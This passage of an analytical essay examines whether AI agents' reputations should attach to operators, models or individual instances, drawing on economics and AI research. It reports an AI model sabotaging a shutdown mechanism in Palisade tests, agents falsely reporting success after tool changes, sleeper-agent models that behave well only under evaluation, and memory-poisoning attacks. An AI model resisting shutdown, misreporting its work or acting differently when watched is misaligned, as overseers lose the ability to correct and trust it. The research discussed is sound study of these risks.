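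Outside coding, the model's average can be a poor guide. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) examined how models rate transcripts of school lessons and found that neither the choice of model nor the choice of prompt explained much of the error. The largest shares came from how particular models, given particular questions or prompts, rated particular transcripts. None of these experiments measured how often agents cheat strangers for money, the figure most useful to a market.

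### One set of weights, several agents

A model can also have different habits in situations it can tell apart. Suppose a developer trains one model both to write code and to find faults in code. The two kinds of prompt look different, and training rewards different things in each, so the model may review code carefully but write it carelessly. It would then make sense to treat the reviewer and the programmer as two agents that share weights. The same could happen with a model that bargains for buyers in some jobs and for sellers in others. Its behaviour has to be the same only where the prompt doesn't show which job it is doing.

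*Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives an extreme example from models that had picked up a Hitler persona in additional training. With no system prompt, they claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. An instruction to be funny when role-playing raised this to 69%, and an instruction to adopt an unexpected character reduced it to zero. Ordinary models would presumably vary less than models that researchers had trained to misbehave. Still, one line from the operator was enough to cause these changes, and a model-level record of 31% would have misled the customers of an operator using either instruction.

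Tests are especially prone to this problem because a model might recognise them. Hu and colleagues point to "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to behave well under evaluation and misbehave when a trigger appeared in deployment. Complaints from real customers are harder for a model to manipulate in this way, which is a reason to base its record on them as well as on benchmarks.

### The same weights on different hosts

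With open-weight models, there is often a hosting provider between the developer and the operator. The provider runs the weights on its own servers and sells access, and it can change how the model behaves without editing anyone's prompt. For instance, it can quantize the model, which means storing each weight with fewer digits, to save money.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out how a customer could detect such changes. The customer collects answers to the same prompts from the host and from a reference copy of the model, then runs a statistical test of whether both sets could come from the same distribution. When Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering four Llama models in summer 2024, eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. *DiFR* (2025) compared hosts of a small Llama model and also found substantial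 differences, but warned that some could be harmless, such as a different template for laying out a conversation.

Customers can get very different agents under the same model name, depending on how the model is set up. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an example. An agent acts by making tool calls, which are requests to other software in a strict format. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that 4,000 test requests to Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 tool calls, all valid. When an engineer first ran the published weights on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, tool calling was so unreliable that he described it as "broken".

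Moonshot AI now tests other companies' copies of its models, and its results show that a copy can match Moonshot's own on one measure but differ on another. In *K2 Vendor Verifier* figures from November 2025 for a later version, K2 Thinking, the host Fireworks' copy and Moonshot's both made only valid tool calls, but Fireworks' made 1,703 and Moonshot's made 1,958. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because two services that Moonshot itself runs differed by only 26 calls.

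Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, compared hosts in the last quarter of 2025, using data from a service that their own company runs. They found differences in speed, how much text hosts would accept and how they handled errors, but did not compare the quality of answers. They conclude that a useful label has to give the host and the date as well as the model version. A closed model like Claude has fewer hosts, but customers have no published weights to check those hosts against.

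### Mistakes that different models share

Different models also tend to fail together, though less than copies of the same model do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, pairs picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same developer agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

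Other tasks show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

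This makes a bad mark against a model more informative, because a complaint about a Claude agent is also some evidence about GPT agents. It also makes the mark less useful as a punishment, because customers who leave a model over a shared fault may meet the fault again at its rival. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured this kind of overlap, using models' internal activity to judge whether each model accepted a claim as true. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs within a family. With a second way of reading the activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse than pairs within a family.

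A fair record for a model would therefore show how rival models did on the same kind of job. Otherwise one developer may lose business over a weakness that the whole industry shares.

### Who pays for a bad mark against a model

The incentives are where the case for the model is weakest. An operator with a record of its own does a job properly when the saving from skimping, *b*, is less than the expected loss, *pV*. If *K* operators of equal size share the record, the loss is spread over all of them, and the condition becomes

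$$b < \frac{pV}{K}$$

Suppose a complaint costs $100 in future profit and has a one-in-ten chance of reaching the record. An operator with its own record will skimp only if doing so saves more than $10. If 500 operators share the record, each will skimp to save anything over two cents. An operator with 40% of the model's business would behave better, because it would bear 40% of the loss.

A harsher rule doesn't help, even if customers would abandon the model altogether whenever any of the 500 operators got caught. If one operator were careful and each of the other 499 had a 1% chance of getting caught in a given month, the model would have a 0.7% chance of keeping its good name through the month, so the careful operator would have almost nothing left to protect.

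Jean Tirole set out the standard theory of shared reputations in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996). In his model, members of a group deal with a new partner each period. Some are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest cheat when it benefits them. Partners know an individual's past only imperfectly, so they also judge members by what they know of the group. If partners could see each individual's past clearly, the group's reputation would not matter. If they saw none of it, members tempted to cheat would have no reason to hold back, and the group would deserve a bad reputation. The same would happen with operators if a market recorded only which model did each job, because partners would know nothing of each operator's past.

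Tirole also shows why a bad name can last. A member who has already cheated has less reputation to lose by cheating again. Partners distrust the group, so they make new members worse offers, which gives those members less reason to behave well. A short period of corruption can therefore hurt a group long after the people responsible have gone. A wave of scams by agents on one model might similarly hurt the honest operators who use it. Those operators can escape the bad name by switching to another model, but the scammers can switch too.

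Restaurant chains offer a real-world test of shared reputation, because a franchisee trades under a name shared with many other owners. It pays for its own cleaning, while the damage from a dirty kitchen falls partly on the rest of the chain. *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* (2009), by Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie, examines health inspections in Los Angeles County. Belonging to a chain gave restaurants an incentive to be clean, but franchised outlets tended to free-ride on the chain's reputation. Hygiene improved significantly when restaurants had to display their own inspection grades, even though chains and regular customers already gave them reasons to keep clean.

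In this comparison the operator is the franchisee and the model's developer is the franchisor. A model-level record works well for faults in the weights, because the developer can retrain them and has a strong reason to do so: it loses business from every operator when its model gets a bad name. But the developer does not decide how operators set up and check their agents. If it takes the blame for their choices, it may restrict all operators, including careful ones.

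Franchisors can inspect their outlets and end a contract. The developer of a closed model has similar powers, since it can cut off an operator's access. A developer that has released weights for anyone to download has to rely on persuasion. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes how Moonshot tries to persuade hosts. Moonshot lets them test their systems before a model's release and plans a public leaderboard of their results, which it expects to make them care more about accuracy. Like the grades in restaurant windows, the leaderboard would give each host its own mark under the shared name.

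### Silent updates and false labels

Even for judging the weights, a record is useful only if the name on it refers to the same weights from month to month. Hu and colleagues object that providers regularly update the models behind their services, often without notice, while the old ratings carry over. The record then describes a model that customers can no longer hire. The travel agency's switch from Claude to GPT creates the same problem if the agency tells nobody, which Hu and colleagues call "config-swap laundering". An operator can also advertise an expensive model and run a cheap one. *The wrapper problem* accepts that if nobody verifies what operators declare about their agents, the declarations are little more than marketing.

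Keeping a separate record for each dated version would deal with announced updates. Li and colleagues found that customers kept using older versions of open-weight models after newer ones came out, so the old records would stay useful for a while. But every release would start with an empty record, and a developer could escape a bad record by changing the version number. The previous version's record can serve as the starting estimate for the new one, with less weight the more past versions have differed from each other.

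Detecting unannounced changes and false labels requires a way to check what is running. *Token Arena* (2026) fingerprints each service by recording its responses to 1,024 fixed prompts and comparing them with responses from the developer's own service, then classifies the service as faithful, drifted, or quantized or modified. Anyone with access to a service can run such a check, but it will miss some changes. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that whether a test could detect quantization depended on the model and the test. Its own method did not mistake a small change in a model's randomness setting for a change of model.

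Stronger checks need the provider's cooperation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes that the provider record some of the model's intermediate calculations for each request, along with a cryptographic hash of each. The client can then repeat part of the work inside secure hardware. If the provider has substituted another model, the numbers will not match. Checking every request this way would take a lot of computation, so *IMMACULATE* (2026) audits a random selection instead. It tests this against providers that swap a 70-billion-parameter model for an 8-billion-parameter one.

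This kind of proof, called attestation, would let a market keep accurate records for models. But it would cover only the weights, so an operator could pass the check and still tell a genuine copy of Claude to stall every customer who asked for a refund.

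## The case for the instance

A customer whose refund stalls has dealt with one particular agent, which has its own instructions, memory and task history. The case for the instance is that the complaint belongs only on that agent's record. Such a record would better predict how the agent will perform on its next job, and any penalty would fall on the agent that misbehaved rather than on agents that had done nothing wrong.

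### Accuracy and fairness

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) explain in *IDs for AI Systems* that instances of the same system can behave differently because users give them different instructions, attackers hijack some of them, and others malfunction. They compare an instance to a single aircraft, whose tail number can be used to look up its incident and maintenance history. An airline needs that history even if the Boeing 747 has a good record overall.

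A pooled record can hide the instances that customers most need to avoid. Suppose attackers hijack five of the 1,000 instances in the earlier fleet and push their complaint rate from 1% to 20%. The fleet's expected total rises from 1,000 complaints a month to 1,095, still below the 1,100 that customers tolerated. If each instance has its own record, a hijacked one will show about four complaints in its first 20 jobs. An instance with the usual 1% complaint rate has less than a one-in-20,000 chance of getting four or more in that many jobs.

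A busy instance's own history also soon counts for more than its model's record. In the earlier example of a model with a 98% success rate, the model's record counted as much as 48 of a new instance's own jobs. An instance that does 100 jobs a month reaches that number in about two weeks.

Agents that exist for only one conversation don't last long enough to build a reputation of their own. Chan and colleagues define an instance as roughly one chat session, which is narrower than the definition used here. For now, they suggest linking each instance to a database of incidents for the whole system. If future agents last longer, they suggest adding a separate history for each instance.

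The fairness argument is that no one should be blamed for what others do with the same model. It is strongest where a person stands to lose, since an instance may have no interests that a bad record could harm. Someone who runs one careful agent should not lose customers because scammers use the same model. Chan and colleagues raise a similar worry that if IDs carry information about users, services might turn people away for sharing some trait with past offenders.

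The argument is much weaker against a record for the operator. If the travel agency neglects its refund agent and loses bookings as a result, it has little to complain about, because it set up both agents. It has a better complaint if an outsider hijacked the refund agent, and separate records for each instance would at least help to show that this had happened.

### Penalties for the agent that acted

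Arbel and colleagues want AI systems to be linked to their human owners, but they also want a "thick" identity, which requires sorting the systems into distinct, lasting units with stable and coherent goals. A penalty can then fall on the unit that did the harm.

They think that holding only humans liable would leave too much harm undeterred. An owner may be abroad, dead, bankrupt or impossible to find, and even an owner the courts can reach often could not have prevented the harm. They imagine a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. Wal-Mart should be liable if a manager ordered the killings, or if the company could easily have prevented them by screening its staff better. Usually, though, a company cannot know what an employee is planning or watch everybody all the time. The employee knows the plan and can simply choose not to carry it out, so a legal system that could punish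 only Wal-Mart would not deter the person best placed to prevent the crime.

Owners of AI agents have the same difficulty. An agent that organises a poetry reading decides whom to invite and what to do about clashing dates, and an owner who checked every decision would gain little by delegating. The agent's goals come from its training, instructions, memory and circumstances, and nobody fully knows them. Arbel and colleagues expect agents to respond to penalties because agents already adjust to costs and obstacles, for instance by moving work to the cloud when the local hardware is slow. On their account, a penalty has to get in the way of the agent's goals and the agent has to know about it, but the agent doesn't have to be conscious.

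A penalty on the wrong agent may achieve nothing. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Everyone blames Anna, whichever twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter her. Suppose instead that both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to whatever Betty has done, and may give her own property to Betty to keep it from the courts. To deter twins like these, the law has to punish both for what either does.

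Thick identity therefore supports a per-instance record only when the instance has goals of its own that a bad record would hinder. An agent that aims only to finish today's booking loses nothing if customers avoid it next month. The same is true of an agent whose goal is for customers to get good trips, whoever books them, if another agent can take over.

Arbel and colleagues end up attaching responsibility to the A-corp, their proposed company that humans own and AIs run, rather than to the instance. They expect thick identity to emerge inside it. The A-corp would own the money and computing power that its AIs need, so the AIs in charge would have a strong reason to share control only with others that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would waste their resources and disappear. The survivors would each behave like a single agent, whether they contained one instance or thousands.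 This is speculative, but it avoids having to decide in advance which instances belong together. The most developed argument for punishing the agent itself therefore supports keeping a record for something much more like a company than an instance.

### Identifiers for instances

A per-instance record needs a name that stays attached to one agent. Chan and colleagues propose an ID that combines a unique identifier with information about the instance, such as safety tests, past incidents and any other instances it has created. In their example, a recommendation agent malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. One forum can block the agent by cancelling its access key, but that does not protect other forums. If the agent presents the same ID everywhere, all the forums can report it to the company that runs it, which can shut it down.

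This works only if the ID is hard to fake. An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the recipient, forge a new one, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent, in which case complaints about that agent would count against the innocent agent the ID belongs to. Chan and colleagues suggest digital signatures to prevent forgery, and recommend limited trials in settings where agents move money or contact people.

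The idea has since spread. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a principle of "traceable identity", which calls for unique, verifiable identifiers and credentials that expire and that an agent cannot pass on. Under this principle, whoever deploys an agent should have it checked again when the agent or its model changes. *AI Identity* (2026) surveys the technical standards, some of which bind an agent's credentials to its human or corporate owner.

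Much of this work is about permission, such as whether an agent may make a payment and on whose behalf. *Synergy* (2026) connects identity to reputation, arguing that without a lasting identity every interaction starts from zero. But an agent can keep its identity and still behave differently, as the travel agency's switch from Claude to GPT showed. The identity system in *SoulAuth* (2026) leaves open whether an agent that moves to new software still has "the same mind".

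### How a job becomes a mark under ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is the main working example of a separate record for each agent. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis published the first draft of *ERC-8004* in August 2025. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that ERC-8004 went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on two other blockchains within a week. By mid-May, owners had registered more than 170,000 agents, though most were placeholders.

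The ERC-8004 standard keeps identities and feedback in separate public registries. *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), a guide from the blockchain infrastructure company QuickNode, describes how feedback works. Suppose the travel agency uses this system for its booking agent.

1. The agency registers the agent. The identity registry creates a token, say number 42, and puts it in the agency's wallet, which is its account on the blockchain. The token links to a file with the agent's name, a description and the web addresses where customers can reach it.
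2. A customer finds the agent, hires it and pays. The payment takes place outside ERC-8004.
3. After the trip, the customer's wallet sends the reputation registry a rating for agent 42, such as 85 with the tag "quality". The customer can attach a longer report.
4. The registry checks who sent the rating. It rejects ratings from the wallet that owns token 42 and from any wallet that the owner has approved to manage the agent.
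5. The registry files the rating under agent 42, along with the customer's wallet address. The customer can revoke it later, but the revoked rating stays visible. Anyone can add a reply, such as evidence of a refund.

There is no official formula for turning ratings into a score. Ethereum's standard provides for a plain average and leaves anything more complex to outsiders. QuickNode, for example, averages the ratings for each tag and discounts those from wallets with little history. Another site could use the same ratings and rank agent 42 quite differently.

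These steps don't prove that a job took place. In the first draft, an agent authorised a customer's feedback when it accepted the task, but the live version accepts ratings from any wallet that the owner has not linked to the agent. QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows one of the earliest ratings, which gave agent 14645 a value of 80 on 30 January. The comment praises the standardising of agent interactions and doesn't mention a job.

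Agent 42's record also leaves out what the agency's other agents have done. If the agency's refund agent, number 43, draws a hundred complaints, agent 42's average stays the same. Ownership is public, so a diligent customer could look up what else the agency's wallet owns. Xiong and colleagues used this information to calculate that 1% of wallets own 58.5% of the agents on Ethereum. But the agency can keep each agent in a different wallet, with nothing in the registry to connect them. It could also use a second wallet to get round the ban on rating its own agents.

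An agent registered on several blockchains has a separate record on each. Its file can list the other registrations, but ERC-8004 does not verify them. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes a way for owners to prove that the registrations are linked. Under that proposal, an agent penalised on one blockchain could not escape the penalty by removing the link.

The owner can also sell the token. The system clears the old payment address, but the ratings stay with number 42, so the buyer takes over a record that another operator earned. The web address in the agent's file may also lead to one running program or to a hundred identical copies. An ERC-8004 record therefore covers whatever the owner registers as an agent, which may not be a single instance.

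### What counts as one instance

In *The Pando Problem*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit compares this puzzle to Pando, a grove of aspens in Utah with around 47,000 genetically identical trees growing from one root system. Each tree seems to be an individual, because someone can chop it down without felling the others. But there is also good reason to count the whole grove, which weighs 6,600 tons, as one organism.

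Kulveit finds several candidates for the individual in AI too: one conversation, one set of weights, or a family of models that keeps its name and character through updates. It could also be a character, since developers could probably recreate one by training a different model to imitate it. The leading models might sometimes even count as one loose collective, because developers train them in similar ways.

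Where reputation attaches affects deterrence because separate instances may not act independently. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and trying to make your hands fight. It is hard to get a real contest because you know too much about what each hand will do. Similarly, two instances that expect each other to act alike may coordinate without exchanging a message. Penalising only one of them would then be like punishing one twin when both share the same goals.

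*This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes experiments by Douglas and colleagues, who distinguish six boundaries an AI system might draw around itself: its weights, a single instance, a collective, a lineage, a character, and a whole system including its scaffold. The experiments test whether models can adopt these boundaries and whether doing so affects their behaviour. If it does, an operator could change whom a penalty deters by editing a prompt. For example, a model told to identify with all its copies might treat the loss of one copy's record as unimportant.

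Arbel and colleagues cite related tests by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the prompt included a warning that the computer held the models' only copy and that they would never run again, models that already resisted shutdown did so more often. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the warning about never running again could have caused the increase on its own.

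A record-keeper needs rules even while these questions are open. Chan and colleagues suggest some for IDs:

| What happens to the agent | Rule for its ID | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pauses and reloads it | Keep the old ID | Its earlier incidents still help to explain its behaviour |
| Someone copies it | Give each branch its own ID, linked to the original's | The branches can now act independently |
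| Someone merges it with another | Create a new ID, linked to both | The two originals may keep running |
| Someone trains its model further | Change the system part of the ID and link to the old one | The training may change its behaviour |

They don't give a separate rule for an agent that receives another's memory, but their general test is whether information is causally relevant to how the agent will act. If an attacker has planted a harmful instruction in the first agent's memory, the second agent will receive it too, so the first agent's incidents are relevant to the second. The first agent's successful jobs are also relevant, though less so if the second agent has different tools or a different model.

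That test works for prediction, but it does not decide which agent is entitled to continue under the old name. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) argues that copying an agent's memory does not copy its authority. Two copies can have the same memories and give the same answers about who they are, but only the authorised successor may continue as the sole continuation of the original. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) similarly argues that identical files are not enough to make two agents one, because someone could install the same files twice or restore them after the owner had revoked the agent's permissions.

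### Ten copies of an agent with 500 good jobs

Suppose a booking agent has completed 500 jobs without a complaint. Its operator makes ten copies of it, including its prompt, tools and memory, and shuts down the original. Customers pay a new agent 40 cents less per job until it has completed 500 jobs, so a 500-job record is worth $200. Making another copy costs $5.

Giving the record to all ten copies is the most informative choice on the first day, because the copies are identical and the 500 jobs are equally good evidence about each of them. With the same starting estimate as before, worth 48 jobs at a 98% success rate, an agent with this record has an expected complaint rate of about 0.18%, compared with 2% for a newcomer. Treating the copies as newcomers would therefore overstate the risk by a factor of about eleven. But anyone who adds up the ten records will count the same 500 jobs as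 5,000.

The old jobs also become less relevant as the copies store new memories. Suppose an attacker hijacks one copy, which then draws 20 complaints in its next 100 jobs. With the inherited record, its success rate is 580 out of 600, or 96.7%. A record that started after the copying would show 80%.

The effect on incentives is worse. The operator earned one record worth $200 and now has ten, worth $2,000 in all. If customers catch one copy cheating, the operator can replace it for $5 with a new copy of a clean one, which comes with the record of 500 good jobs. The operator would never face the lower pay for newcomers that ought to make replacement expensive.

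If only one copy receives the record, as a single authorised successor would, ruining that record still costs $200. But on the first day, a customer who pays extra for that copy will get the same service as from any of the other nine. Those nine also have little to lose, since the operator can replace any of them for $5.

If no copy inherits the original's record, operators can't multiply a good reputation by copying an agent. But moving an agent to a new server can amount to copying it and deleting the original, so this routine maintenance would erase the agent's history. An honest operator that wanted ten experienced agents would also have to accept $2,000 in reduced pay.

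| Who receives the record | Information on the first day | Cost of ruining a copy's record |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | Accurate for every copy | $5, as long as a clean copy remains |
| One | Accurate for one, too pessimistic for nine | $200 for the successor, $5 at first for the rest |
| None | Too pessimistic for every copy | $5 at first, rising towards $200 as each copy builds a record |

Giving the record to all ten is therefore better for predicting behaviour, but giving it to only one is better for deterring misconduct. The links that Chan and colleagues propose offer a compromise, in which each copy starts its own record and customers can also look up the original's. But if the link led customers to trust every copy fully, the operator could again replace a cheating copy for $5. Preventing this would require counting one copy's misconduct against the others as well.

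All these rules depend on somebody noticing the copying. An operator with an ERC-8004 token could let all ten copies answer at the web address for agent 42, and customers would see one agent with 500 good jobs. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that users can also avoid the links between IDs by pasting an old instance's inputs into a new one. The company that runs the system could look for this by comparing its users' inputs, but Chan and colleagues consider such checks invasive and perhaps appropriate only where the stakes are high.

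## The case that no unit can carry a reputation

The cases for the operator, the model and the instance all assume that reputation can work for AI agents if it attaches to the right unit. Hu and colleagues reject that assumption. They argue that reputation needs someone whose identity and habits last and who minds losing a good name, and that agents built on language models meet none of these conditions.

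The title of their paper refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states, with gaps in memory between them. They argue that scoring an agent is like giving a credit score to someone with this disorder, because the score belongs to a name and a different personality may be present next time. Courts have tried holding each personality responsible, treating the personalities as symptoms, and holding the body responsible for everything, but have never settled on one approach. In their view, an agent has no equivalent of the single body that a person with the disorder has.

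### Reputation as a feedback loop

Hu and colleagues describe reputation as a loop. When a booking agent arranges a trip, for example, customers and rating sites judge the work, then reward or punish the agent by recommending or avoiding it. Their judgments add up to a reputation under the agent's name. A good reputation leads new customers to trust the agent with their trips, which gives people more conduct to judge.

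They draw on biology, game theory and economics to list eight conditions that the loop needs, and they identify four features of language-model agents that, in pairs, break all eight.

| Precondition | What it requires | Features said to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | Whoever earned the ratings is still doing the work | Replaceable parts, free copying |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Changeable persona, replaceable parts |
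| Iteration | The same parties deal with each other repeatedly | Changeable persona, replaceable parts |
| Memory | The rated party and the community both remember what happened | Detachable memory, free copying |
| Observability | Others can see the conduct or get reliable reports of it | Changeable persona, replaceable parts |
| Sanction sensitivity | Losing reputation hurts | Detachable memory, free copying |
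| Costly identity | A new name is expensive | Replaceable parts, free copying |
| Social learning | Others see what happens to cheats and adjust | Detachable memory, free copying |

Observability has an exact form in a model by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, in which people help strangers because onlookers may later help them in return. If helping costs *c* and gives the other person a benefit *b*, cooperation can last only when the chance *q* of knowing that person's reputation satisfies

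$$q > \frac{c}{b}$$

If a favour costs $2 and is worth $10 to the recipient, people need to know each other's reputations in more than a fifth of their encounters.

Hu and colleagues trace all eight conditions to the human body, which persists, can suffer and is impossible to copy cheaply.

### Four features of language-model agents

The travel agency's switch from Claude to GPT illustrates *replaceable parts*. Hu and colleagues compare an agent to the Ship of Theseus, whose owners replace every plank. They complain that a web address or a wallet identifies only the "container", while the model and configuration inside it determine how the agent behaves.

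A model has a *changeable persona* if the character it plays can vary. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how a model learns from text to simulate many characters, and how further training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Hu and colleagues infer that there is no stable self beneath the roles. They cite a finding that giving a model a different persona can make its output up to six times as toxic. Marks and colleagues are more hopeful. They recommend reasoning about an assistant's psychology much as one would about a person's, which would make little sense if its character didn't help predict its behaviour.

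An agent has *detachable memory* because its model's weights stay fixed while it works. Anything it retains between conversations is stored in files that its operator can edit or erase and attackers can tamper with. In one attack that Hu and colleagues cite, researchers planted false memories with 98.2% success just by sending the agent ordinary queries. Hu and colleagues also imagine a "virtual jail", in which someone writes into an agent's prompt that it has been punished. The agent may express regret and promise to reform, but anything it learned from the punishment is lost when the context resets.

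An operator can replace a punished instance with an identical copy in seconds, at no cost. Hu and colleagues cite proofs that cooperation suffers when participants can get new names for free, and that no useful reputation score can both treat all identifiers alike and resist fake ones.

### Three kinds of laundering

These features allow people to separate a reputation from the conduct that earned it, and Hu and colleagues distinguish three ways of doing so.

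In *config-swap laundering*, the operator changes an agent's configuration but keeps its name. Suppose an agent that reviews contracts earns excellent ratings by checking everything twice. Its operator then removes the second check to save money, and new customers still see the old ratings.

*Clean-slate laundering* means resetting an identity to escape a bad reputation. For example, an operator might close a shopping agent that has drawn complaints about hidden fees, then offer the same agent under a new name.

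In *fork laundering*, a company exploits the reputation of someone else's agent by copying it. The company might train a model on a trusted tax agent's answers, then alter the copy to favour products that pay a commission. Customers trust the copy because it seems familiar. The copy may resemble the original only partly, however. *AgentHabit* (2026), a benchmark that profiles how agents carry out everyday tasks, found that training a model on another model's work changed only part of the trained model's profile.

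In each example, a person or company launders a reputation because the reputation is worth money. This counts against the claim that no unit can carry a reputation. If customers could connect the shopping agent's old and new names to one operator, the operator would have a reputation to lose.

### Whether past conduct still predicts

A record can inform customers only if agents behave somewhat consistently. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for lasting habits in recordings of agents. They sampled 27,803 recordings from a set of 345,667, covering 80 models in 50 scaffolds, and measured 318 features, such as how often an agent planned its next step. After adjusting for the task and the scaffold, they kept a feature only if it was stable within a task, carried over to other tasks and distinguished between models.

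Of the 318 features, 79 passed. Agents therefore have habits that persist when the task changes, though the test was fairly lenient, since a feature could pass even if differences between models made up only a tenth of its remaining variation. Most of the 79 concern word choice, and none directly measures honesty.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the models' conduct with their answers to personality questionnaires and found an average correlation of only 0.11. This weakens some of the evidence for a changeable persona, because that evidence relies on what models say about themselves. *Identity Is More Than Recall* found that such descriptions are easy to alter. After the software's labels in an agent's start-up text were changed, the agent gave its full name in seven of eight self-descriptions, up from one. But customers rate the jobs an agent does, and an agent that is vague about who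 it is may still book flights reliably.

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an operator changes the model and keeps everything else. They gave three open-weight models the same persona and memories, then put each through 96 workplace scenarios, most of which included pressure to break a rule. Restarting an agent on the same model changed its compliance by less than a percentage point. Replacing Gemma with GLM lowered compliance by 3.3 points, and replacing Gemma with DeepSeek lowered it by 2.5, though the DeepSeek result was only just significant. Switching between GLM and DeepSeek made no measurable difference.

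The 3.3-point drop more than doubled the share of runs with a violation, from 2.9% to 6.2%. A customer could not have discovered this by asking the models, because all three professed a strong commitment to the rules in every run. These results support Hu and colleagues on the danger of silent swaps, but not the further claim that an agent's score is "systematically misleading", because even after the worst of these swaps the old record would have overstated compliance by only about three points. A swap to a much weaker model could lower compliance more, and multiple-choice scenarios may miss differences that would appear in real work.

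How much a model's persona drifts depends on the task. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tracked three models' internal activity over conversations of up to 15 turns. The models drifted away from their usual assistant character in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, but stayed within its normal range when coding and writing. How close a model stayed to that character depended mostly on the user's latest message. Practical requests, which are most of what a booking agent receives, tended to keep it in character.

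But agents' jobs can run much longer than 15 turns. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises research in which models strayed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. *AgentHabit* found that prompts changed some habits easily and others hardly at all, so operators can partly control how far a persona moves.

In at least one situation, a long, good record could lead customers to the wrong agent. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) changed agents' tools without telling them. Agents with experience of the task then failed most of the time, while agents new to it mostly succeeded. The experienced agents repeated calls that used to work, without checking the current instructions, and then reported success. The problem got worse with more experience.

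Suppose an airline changes its booking system without notice. An agent with 500 good jobs might then be a worse choice than a beginner, even though its operator has changed nothing. Giving recent ratings more weight would expose the failure sooner. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) proposes a system that does this, and reports that its rating scheme could tell agents apart in a field study of 5,000. That is encouraging, but telling agents apart is easier than predicting how well they will perform.

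### Whether anyone has to feel the sanction

Hu and colleagues also argue that punishing an agent achieves nothing under any of the four usual justifications for punishment. Deterrence fails because the agent carries no fear from one session to the next. Retribution fails because it needs someone who can suffer. Locking the offender away is futile when an identical copy can take over. Rehabilitation requires moral growth, but retraining is a technical job done by someone else.

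An agent instance may well feel nothing, but in a market the prospect of losing future profit still deters misconduct, as long as somebody stands to lose the money and can change how the agent works. If an agent mishandles refunds, retraining it is all the rehabilitation its customers need.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) presents an economic model in which an agent, or whoever controls it, weighs the future income from a good record against the gain from cheating once and starting again from a worse position. That income depends on how good the ratings are and how much history supports them. In the model, reputation can deter cheating when starting again is costly and rebuilding is slow, whether or not the agent itself minds losing its record. Adding a deposit that a cheat would forfeit strengthens the deterrent but makes honest work more expensive.

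The eight preconditions look much less demanding if different parties can meet different ones. An operator remembers complaints, loses money over them and can learn from a rival's disgrace. Its agents need only behave consistently enough for customers to predict their work. Hu and colleagues show that an instance is unlikely to meet all eight by itself, but they draw a broader conclusion.

Models may also respond somewhat to reputation. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), models played experts selling treatments that buyers could not judge. Experts with default preferences planned to under-treat serious problems about 6 percentage points more often without a reputation system than with one. But self-interested experts, whom a sanction ought to affect most, under-treated about as often either way. Repeated dealings did little to keep experts honest,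 because the buyers were also models and did not punish dishonesty.

The virtual jail probably understates what a memory file can do. In tests by Kang and colleagues, a persona and three short memories of resisting pressure raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but made no clear difference to the other two models. An operator that wrote serious complaints into an agent's memory might raise compliance by a similar amount on some models.

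### Replies on corporations, operators and better models

Corporations have replaceable parts too. A hotel can change its cook, its manager and its cleaning firm without changing its name, and its reviews stay useful partly because an owner who let standards fall would lose bookings. Hu and colleagues reply that people stand behind corporations, but they thereby concede most of the argument, because people stand behind most agents too.

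The objection to holding the operator responsible is principal erosion, meaning that human control fades as agents delegate to other agents. This objection works only for agents that nobody owns, because any other agent has an operator that can still lose business.

Their reply about improving models is the best of the three. They say better training may make an agent's persona more stable, but it does not stop anyone from replacing parts, wiping memories or making copies. This is true, and a safer model does not protect against an operator that swaps it for a worse one.

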